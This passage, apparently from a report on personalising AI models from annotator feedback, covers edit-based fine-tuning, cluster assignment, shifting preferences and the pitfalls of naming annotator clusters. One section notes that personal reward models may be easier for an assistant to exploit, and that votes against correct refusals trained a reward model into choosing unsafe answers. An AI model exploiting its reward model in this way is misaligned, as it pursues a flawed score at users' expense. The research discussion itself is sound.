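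3. GPT-5 looks at pairs where a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis".
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning, after accounting for length.

They used Community Alignment, a dataset that records annotators' IDs, to find which of these effects vary most from person to person. The effect of writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points varied most by far. Paragraphs made replies much less likely to win overall, but the model estimates that 18 per cent of annotators prefer them.

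The model assumes that the strength of the preference follows a bell curve, and the 18 per cent who prefer paragraphs are the part of the curve on the other side of zero. The figure therefore isn't evidence that they form a separate cluster. A developer could still give them paragraphs, whether or not they do.

To personalise the feature, Movva and colleagues first fitted a general model to the half of the annotators with the least feedback. For each of the others, they estimated a personal weight from 1 to 16 conversations, starting from the general weight. This is partial pooling again, because the personal weight of someone with little feedback stays close to the general one.

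After 16 conversations, predictions of an annotator's other choices improved by up to 1.1 per cent on AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The improvement is small, but it comes from a single preference that the developer can read and the user can check. The researchers acknowledge that less transparent methods may predict choices better.

### Training on edits when later users differ

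People who edit a model's drafts may not resemble the people who use the model later. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* tests two versions of this mismatch with simulated users. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 edited summaries and, separately, on 10,000 edited emails. Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, made the edits according to a hidden list of preferences for each type of document.

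They created two kinds of editor. The thorough editor fixed everything on the list, while the partial editor fixed only some of it each time. The user at test time was always thorough, so a model trained on partial edits was tested with a user who edited differently. In a second test, Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen as the simulated user.

The researchers compared four methods. The first trains the model to imitate the edited texts. The second uses Direct Preference Optimization, with the edited text as the winner and the original draft as the loser. The third combines the two, and the last keeps all three trained models and learns which to use from how much the user edits. For summaries, the average amount of editing, relative to the length of the draft, was:

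| Method | Thorough edits, Qwen user | Partial edits, Qwen user | Thorough edits, Llama user | Partial edits, Llama user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Both combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Choosing between models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

Imitation worked much worse with partial edits, because the model learned to write texts that still needed work. Preference training is less sensitive to this in theory, since it only needs the edited text to be better than the draft. Combining the two worked best for summaries, but with partially edited emails it did worse than preference training alone.

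Changing the simulated user from Qwen to Llama made little difference to the ranking of the methods. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on how people edit, but it doesn't show what happens when later users want something else, because both simulated users had the same hidden preferences. If everyone in the training data had wanted bullet points and a new user wanted prose, all the trained models would probably write bullet points, and choosing between them wouldn't help.

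Cluster models could help here, provided that one of the clusters wants prose and the developer can tell which users belong in it.

### Placing a new user

A new user has given no feedback, so the developer has to start with a default. P-RLHF uses a generic user embedding, which favours the majority. In the test with simulated length preferences, new users got long summaries because seven of the ten workers preferred them.

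The developer can then update the default as the user makes choices. Suppose 70 per cent of people belong to a cluster that picks bullet points over paragraphs 90 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent belong to one that picks them only 20 per cent of the time. If a new user picks paragraphs twice, the probability that they belong to the second cluster is

(0.3 × 0.8²) / (0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.96

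Two choices are enough here because the clusters disagree strongly about the question. If one cluster picked paragraphs 45 per cent of the time and the other 55 per cent, the same two choices would raise the probability only from 0.30 to 0.39. Movva and colleagues similarly found that, with few conversations per person, choosing conversations whose replies differed most in format improved predictions more than choosing at random.

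With edits, the developer can try each cluster's model and see which one the user edits least. The method that chooses between models in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* works this way. It tries each model once, then picks the one with the lowest value of

(average editing so far) − a√(log t / N)

Here t is the number of drafts so far, N is how many of them came from that model, and a sets how much to explore. The second term favours models that have had few trials. As a result, the user gets some worse drafts, and an assistant with 50 clusters would need at least 50 drafts to try every cluster's model.

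### When a user's preferences change

A cluster that suits a user at first can stop suiting them when their preferences change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models notice such changes. It contains six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Sometimes a life event changes what a user wants, and the user mentions the event but not the new preference. In one example, a woman who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct advice.

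Each of the 4,245 questions offers five replies. When a preference has changed, one reply usually fits the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the correct reply 52.8 per cent of the time. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 25 per cent if they had spread their errors evenly across the four wrong replies.

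This excess is small, and the models also did poorly on questions about unchanged preferences, so outdated beliefs explain only part of their difficulty. The researchers also kept only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history, which makes the scores lower than they would be in ordinary use.

A further test gives better evidence that models fail to infer changes in a user's preferences. For 200 questions, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations, and neither did better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 percentage points, respectively. Asking users whether their preferences have changed may work better than searching through their old conversations.

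To make the changes realistic, the researchers also surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned event might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of events, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these changes may be noise, and comparing them with changes after planned events that never happened would help show how much.

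HorizonBench didn't test cluster models, but these models have the same problem if they use old feedback to assign people to clusters. The chief executive's past choices would keep her in the cluster of people who like Socratic discussion until she had made enough new choices to outweigh the old ones.

### Who loses from personalisation

Raj reports that PEBS helped 71.9 per cent of annotators and hurt 28.1 per cent. Some losses are unavoidable, because a personal adjustment for someone close to the average adds noise and corrects little.

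People with unusual preferences and little feedback have more to lose when their estimates draw on other people's ratings. Suppose one annotator in the bullet-point example has a true average 0.6 points above the group's, which is three standard deviations. With six ratings, partial pooling moves their estimate halfway back to the group's average, on average, for an expected squared error of 0.10. Using only their own ratings would give 0.04. If annotators' true averages follow a bell curve and the developer uses the average of the high cluster, the error is about 0.24. That is still better than the 0.36 from using the whole group's average, but it is the largest error of the three personalised designs.

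Raj warns that people from underrepresented populations could lose out if they have contributed fewer ratings, since PEBS draws them further towards the average. Developers can check for this by reporting errors separately for people with few ratings and for those far from any cluster's centre, because the average over everyone can improve while these people's results get worse.

Personalisation can also make a model less safe. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) measured what it calls a personalisation tax. When reward models were trained for individuals, their safety and reasoning performance fell on two datasets but stayed stable on the Reddit summaries. The effect therefore seems to depend on what people disagree about, and learning a preference for short summaries is unlikely to make a model less safe.

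Votes on LMArena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots, show how a harmful preference gets into the data. Movva and colleagues estimate that refusing a request lowers a reply's chance of winning there by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature they found in the votes. When the researchers read the pairs where this feature was strongest, they found that the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, rather than refusals of harmless requests, which voters might reasonably dislike. The other reply was often unsafe.

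A reward model trained on these votes chose the safe answer only 8.9 per cent of the time on a standard test, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The researchers then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest. This raised the score to 46.2 per cent without a significant loss on the rest of the test, which included mathematics and following instructions.

The model was a pooled one, so a model can learn a harmful preference without personalisation. But clustering could make the problem worse if it groups people who vote against refusals and developers train a model on their votes alone. That model might predict the group's choices very well, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would consider it a success.

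*One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that reward models trained on one user's past feedback can exaggerate extreme preferences and may be easier for an assistant to exploit, because they learn from little data. It suggests combining personal rewards with a shared safety model that filters unsafe answers. Movva and colleagues would personalise only low-risk features, such as whether answers use paragraphs or bullet points, and would not personalise political views, to avoid creating echo chambers.

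Both approaches require someone to decide which preferences the assistant shouldn't serve. Formatting is easy to decide, but refusals are harder because the same feature can cover both a toxic request and a medical question that a cautious model wrongly refuses. A developer who reverses every vote against a refusal would also overrule people who rightly objected.

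## What goes wrong when a cluster is given a name?

A clustering algorithm produces lists of people and some averages. Someone then names one of the lists "prefers brevity", and many people who later use the cluster, including those who train models on it, will see only the name.

### How a cluster gets its label

Analysts usually name clusters by comparing their averages and picking words that fit. *Generative artificial intelligence literacy profiles and workforce readiness among pre-professional nursing students* sorts 712 students into three classes by their scores on five aspects of AI literacy. It calls the class that scored lowest on all five the low literacy group, the class that scored highest the high literacy group, and the class in between the moderate literacy group. *Public attitudes to genetic technology for invasive pest control* uses more colourful names, dividing 1,149 people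 into "Certain Objectors", "Fence Sitters", "Cautious Supporters" and "Certain Supporters".

An analyst can also read the feedback of a few typical members, or ask a language model to summarise it. With Sorensen and colleagues' value profiles, by contrast, the descriptions exist before the clusters do.

Reading only typical members makes a cluster look more uniform than it is. In the earlier crowd of 200 deleters, the "heavy" cluster averages 38 per cent deletions, but its members range from about 30 to over 50 per cent. The ten members closest to the average would all be between about 37 and 39 per cent, so an analyst who reads only those ten will miss the spread that a random sample would show.

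Some researchers then check the name against the same data they used to choose it. *Potential profile analysis of return-to-work readiness and self-efficacy* names one group of cancer patients "Proactive Maintenance-High Efficacy" because of its high scores on those scales, then reports the group's high scores on the individual items as evidence that the name is valid. This check could hardly have failed, because the name was already based on those scores. With annotator groups, testing the name on held-out feedback would give it a real chance of failing.

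### Turning a summary into a kind of person

An algorithm could produce three classes of students by cutting one continuous scale into pieces, so a name like "low literacy group" can wrongly suggest a separate kind of student. Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology*, describe a warning sign called the salsa effect. If the classes' averages form roughly parallel lines on a graph, the classes are probably levels of the same thing, like mild, medium and hot salsa.

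Latent class analysis sorts people into unobserved groups by their pattern of answers to several questions. Sorgente and colleagues reviewed 313 such analyses, and none mentioned the salsa effect, in which the classes differ only in degree, like mild, medium and hot salsa. Only four tested their classes on a different dataset, and another 12 used a separate part of the same sample. Most of the class names are therefore based on one set of people.

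Naming clusters doesn't settle how many there are. In 2016 Bonikowski and DiMaggio used nearly 1,000 people's answers to 23 survey questions to identify four types of American nationalism, which they named creedal, disengaged, restrictive and ardent. Eger and Hjerm argued that the model didn't fit and that the data supported only one type. In *Mapping culture with latent class analysis* (2022), Bonikowski and DiMaggio reply that their critics' own standard, which requires a model to reproduce the data almost exactly, would lead to 29 types. They prefer four because that model balances accuracy against simplicity, its types are easier to interpret, and similar types appear in other surveys and countries.

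This is a good defence of the names as a summary. Bonikowski and DiMaggio compare the number of classes to the scale of a map, and say that it is usually unrealistic to expect clear boundaries between groups with different attitudes. They also argue that an artificial set of classes couldn't be related to so many political opinions and demographic variables in the ways that theory predicts, but it could be if the analyst had divided up a real, continuous difference. A class of tall people, cut from a smooth range of heights, would have bigger feet than a class of short people, although "tall" isn't a separate kind of person.

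A developer who takes cluster names literally may train two models, one for "heavy deleters" and one for "light deleters", when a length setting would serve both groups better.

### Describing the average as if it fitted every member

About 31 per cent of the heavy deleters are closer to the average for the whole crowd than to that of their own cluster. Someone whose edits are 31 per cent deletions is a heavy deleter and someone at 29 per cent is a light one, even though they edit almost identically. *Latent variables analysis in person-oriented research* (von Eye, Wiedermann and von Weber, 2023) reports that results for a population often don't represent its subpopulations at all. Results for a cluster can likewise fail to represent its members.

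The name also hides uncertainty about who belongs to the cluster. Sorgente and colleagues give the example of someone with a 60 per cent chance of belonging to one class, 30 per cent to another and 10 per cent to a third. Hard assignment puts this person in the first class, and the label then looks as certain for them as for anyone else. Cintron, Loken and McCoach (2022), in *A Cautionary Note about Having the Right Mixture Model*, study an example with a known number of classes and no sampling error, and warn that even the right model can put people in the wrong class.

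Researchers often summarise this uncertainty with an index called entropy, which is 1 if every placement is certain and 0 if placement is no better than guessing. Many guides recommend a value of at least 0.8. Of the 313 analyses in the review, about 40 per cent didn't report entropy for their final classes, and about 39 per cent of the rest had a value below 0.8.

### Naming a motive after seeing only behaviour

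Methodologists call it a "naming fallacy" to trust a class name that is too simple for the class it describes. For example, the name may reflect one difference between clusters and ignore a larger one. Suppose that deletions make up 40 per cent of one cluster's edits and 36 per cent of another's, while formatting changes make up 35 per cent of the first cluster's edits and 5 per cent of the second's. Naming the first cluster "prefers brevity" would emphasise the four-point difference in deletions and omit the 30-point difference in formatting.

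Naming a cluster also attributes a motive to its members. Ruth, Sam and Tess had identical edit histograms, but only Ruth was deleting text because she wanted shorter answers. Krishna and colleagues gave the label "On a mission" to Wikipedia contributors who worked in short bursts. They had measured only how much people edited and when, so some of these contributors may just have had free time for a few days.

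Language models may be especially likely to make this mistake if an analyst asks them what the annotators value. The question implies that the feedback reflects a value, so a model will probably name one even if the evidence is poor. It would be safer to ask the model to describe what the annotators did, and separately to suggest possible reasons, with "unclear" as an acceptable answer.

### Keeping the label when the behaviour changes

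A label can stay in a database long after it stops being accurate. Suppose annotators are split into two equal clusters and all labelled correctly, and each month 8 per cent of each cluster moves to the other. If nobody updates the labels, they will be right for about 68 per cent of annotators after six months and 56 per cent after a year, compared with 50 per cent for labels assigned at random.

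Reclustering corrects the memberships, but someone then has to decide which new cluster gets the old name, and the obvious choice is the most similar one. If the named cluster's average share of deletions falls from 52 per cent to 47 and then to 42, each change looks small enough to keep the name. After a few rounds, the "heavy deleters" may delete no more than the other annotators did at first.

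Harry and Feng (2026) argue in *Personas Are Not People* that a fixed description of a person can be wrong even if the person doesn't change over the long term, because identity is a state that a situation brings out. They are writing about simulated people, which a language model plays from a written profile called a persona. In one example, a city tests the wording of a flood warning on simulated residents. A real resident might ignore a text message from the city but leave at once when a neighbour knocks. A persona that includes "distrusts authorities" predicts that no warning will work, and one without it predicts that every warning will. Similarly, someone who cuts work emails to three lines may want every detail in an answer about their medication.

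Harry and Feng draw part of their evidence from Reddit posts that Harry and colleagues had already analysed. In the earlier analysis, differences between people accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation, averaged over 26 scales. Harry and Feng estimate about 1 per cent for five personality traits, after correcting for the small number of posts per person. This suggests that many of the apparently stable differences were noise. The other 99 per cent includes measurement error, so not all of it comes from people responding to situations.

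The language model that played the fixed personas made the simulated people far too consistent, with 91 per cent of the variation falling between people. It also applied the personas very literally. In another test, simulated people rated the appeal of advertisements for a clinical trial from 1 to 5. Whatever the advertisement's theme, ratings were close to 2 for personas that distrusted the healthcare system, 3 for neutral ones and 4 for trusting ones. An assistant with "prefers brevity" in its prompt might similarly shorten everything.

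Harry and Feng also prove that, under two assumptions, fixed personas can't reproduce how one person's reactions to a situation differ from those of others of the same type. One assumption is that the persona contains no information about these differences. This may be false for behavioural clusters, which analysts build from people's reactions to many tasks, so the proof doesn't rule out accurate cluster labels.

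In Harry and Feng's alternative, the situation determines which of several identity states, such as parent or employee, the model acts out. This produced more realistic variation, but it was no better at matching individual people's reactions, where correlations were close to zero for every design. The naming problem also remains, because someone still has to decide which identity states a person can have. Harry and Feng acknowledge this, and they had to revise their mechanism several times before it passed their checks.

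### Poor work or a minority view?

One of the most damaging names for a cluster is "unreliable", because a developer who believes it will probably discard the members' feedback. But patterns in people's mistakes can be useful. Nguyen, Lease and Wallace (2019), in *Explainable Modeling of Annotations in Crowdsourcing*, studied workers who marked the names of people, places and organisations in text. They clustered the words each worker had labelled, rather than the workers themselves, to show what kinds of mistakes that worker made.

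Their method uses all the workers' labels to estimate each word's true label and how often each worker is right. It then divides a worker's labels into four sets: names the worker found, names the worker missed, ordinary words correctly left unmarked, and ordinary words marked as names. Within each set, it groups words with similar features, such as capital letters or punctuation. The names one worker missed formed three clusters. The first contained words with punctuation, such as "O'Donnell", the second words in capitals, such as "BNP", and the third and largest mostly nationalities, such as "Canadian" and "Korean".

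Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the clusters helped people predict a worker's mistakes. They recruited 111 people online and showed them some of a worker's correct and incorrect labels, either as plain lists or in clusters. For each question, participants chose which of two new items the worker had labelled incorrectly. Those who saw clusters were right 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 51.8 per cent for those who saw lists (p = 0.04).

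This is modest evidence that clusters help. The people who saw clusters also saw each cluster's size and most common features, so the feature lists may have helped more than the grouping. Early trials had proved too hard, so the researchers kept only the workers and questions that were easiest for a statistical model to predict. That model used the same kinds of word features as the lists, which probably made the lists more useful than usual.

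The method also requires each comparison to have a true label. Suppose ten annotators compare 50 pairs of answers, and in each pair one answer gives direct advice and the other recommends seeing a professional. Seven annotators always choose the direct advice and three always choose the other answer. A method that estimates the true labels from these choices will probably match the majority and mark the three as wrong on all 50 pairs. It would then rate them as the worst annotators in the project because they hold a minority view.

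A developer can use three checks to separate these possibilities:

| Check | Careless work | Misread instruction | Different view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the item later | The answer often changes | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same |
| Explain what the question means | Little improvement | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |
| Ask questions with verifiable answers | Many mistakes | Mistakes only where the misreading matters | Few mistakes |

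The worker who missed nationalities had probably misread the instructions, because whether "Canadian" counts as a name depends on the rules of the task. Explaining the rules should fix that, but the explanation must not hint at the answer the developer wants, or people with a different view may comply. It is also best to apply the checks to individuals rather than to whole clusters, since one cluster can contain both careless people and people with an unusual view, and one person can be both.

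### One cluster, different responses

Even if a cluster holds a real minority view, how a developer should respond depends on the annotators' role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles. As extensions of the designers, annotators try to judge as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them. As evidence, they help the designers learn facts or a community's views. As authorities, they represent the wider population and have some right to decide, so the designers have a reason to comply even when they disagree.

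Suppose that 12 of 100 annotators consistently rate jokes about a particular religion as offensive, and the other 88 don't. Applied to this cluster, Coyne's distinctions lead to very different responses:

| Role of the annotators | Response to the 12 |
|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | Compare their ratings with the designers' own judgment. If they differ, retrain the 12 or stop using their ratings |
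| Evidence about facts, such as whether the jokes do harm | Find out whether the 12 know something the others don't, perhaps because the jokes are about them |
| Evidence about a community's views | Record the 12 to 88 split instead of a majority verdict, and check that the annotators resemble the community |
| Authority | Use a fair procedure to decide, which could be a majority vote or one that gives a minority group more weight |

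Coyne treats majority rule as a starting point for annotators with authority, partly because people who lose one vote have other chances to be in the majority. Clustering can show whether this is true. If the same 12 people lose nearly every vote, they have a much stronger case for extra weight than 12 people who lost only one.

Annotators may be meant to extend the designers' judgment or to represent the public, and a developer who confuses these roles can erase a minority without intending to. Removing annotators who disagree with the designers is reasonable for the first role, but not if the developer then presents the results as the public's views. OpenAI's researchers used 75 per cent agreement with their own labels as a rough cutoff when they selected contractors. They said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so the cutoff suited their purpose, but a cluster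 of those contractors would not be a sample of public opinion.

Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering". A company that kept most of the control over how a model behaves might say that its annotators determined the behaviour, and so appear to share the blame for harm. Cluster names make this easier, because "our safety-minded users wanted this" sounds like a decision by users even though the company may have written the instructions, chosen the number of clusters and made up the name.

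How a developer should respond to a cluster's preferences can also vary between features. Coyne recommends separate training pipelines for different kinds of question. Annotators would mainly extend the designers' judgment on style, provide evidence about medical facts, and have authority over political controversies. A developer could therefore overrule a cluster's preference about exclamation marks but would still have to defer to a representative sample on whether the assistant should discuss a disputed election.

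### Does a label represent people who never saw it?

A cluster's label can represent its members in a statistical sense, describing them accurately without their knowledge, just as an opinion poll represents people who will never read the results. But people who answer a poll have at least seen the questions. An annotator who only chose between pairs of answers was never asked whether they preferred brevity. An analyst or a language model supplied that wording afterwards.

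A claim that a cluster speaks for its members is much harder to justify. According to Coyne, annotators can gain authority if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to be bound by their decisions. A behavioural cluster will rarely meet the first condition, because the algorithm selects its members for being alike. The members also never agreed to act together, and most won't know that the cluster exists. The developer can report that the members chose shorter answers, but shouldn't claim that they asked for the assistant to give shorter answers.

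Members who see their label can object to it, but their agreement is weak evidence that it is right. Most people in the choice-blindness experiment failed to object even when researchers had switched their choices. A better test is to show each member four labels, only one of which belongs to their cluster, and ask which fits best. If the labels contained no information, about a quarter of members would pick their own cluster's label. The developer should also check how often outsiders pick the same label, because nearly everyone might choose a label like "values clear answers".

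### Why name clusters at all?

Despite these problems, naming clusters is useful, because hardly anyone could tell from a list of numbers whether a grouping was wrong. A user can't object to having the coordinates (0.31, −1.2, 0.08) in a model's embedding space, but if the assistant tells them it has put them in a group that prefers short answers, they can reply that they were in a hurry last week. Naming a cluster can also help the developer notice a bad grouping, for example if the best description turns out to be "people who were given poems to edit". Nguyen and colleagues suggest similar uses for clusters of mistakes, such as rewriting a confusing instruction or sending a worker specific feedback.

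Letting users correct their group's name works best if the name affects the model's behaviour. In Sorensen and colleagues' system, the model takes the written profile as input, so correcting the text can change its predictions. If a developer forms a cluster from embeddings and names it afterwards, a user can correct the name and still get the same answers. In that case, the developer would also have to let the user change groups or leave the grouping.

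*Beyond one-size-fits-all evidence* similarly recommends treating statistical profiles as useful summaries of how patients differ, not as fixed labels that replace attention to the individual.

### Rewriting "prefers brevity"

A better label describes what people did and how far the evidence goes. Here is how a developer might replace "prefers brevity" for an invented cluster:

| | Entry |
|---|---|
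| Short name | High share of deletions, emails and news summaries, March 2026 |
| Observed behaviour | Deletions made up 52 per cent of members' edits on average, compared with 30 per cent for all annotators |
| Tasks | The same 40 drafts for everyone: 20 work emails and 20 news summaries, all by one model |
| Dates | 2 to 27 March 2026 |
| Size | 46 of 200 annotators |
| Spread | The middle half of members ranged from 44 to 59 per cent. Six were below 41 per cent, closer to the average for everyone than to the cluster's |
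| Stability | When the analyst split each person's edits in half, 39 of the 46 were in this cluster both times. In June, 38 edited a new set of similar drafts, and 29 were still in it |
| Separate group? | No evidence. Artificial crowds that varied smoothly produced clusters just as tight |
| Reasons for deleting | Unknown. Nobody asked the members or varied their deadlines |

This label takes longer to read, but it prevents several mistakes. A developer can see that it doesn't cover medical questions, that nine of the 38 people who returned in June had left the cluster, and that a setting for length may work better than a separate model. If the members later edit similar drafts with plenty of time and still make about half of their edits deletions, the developer will have some reason to add to the label that they prefer shorter emails and news summaries.
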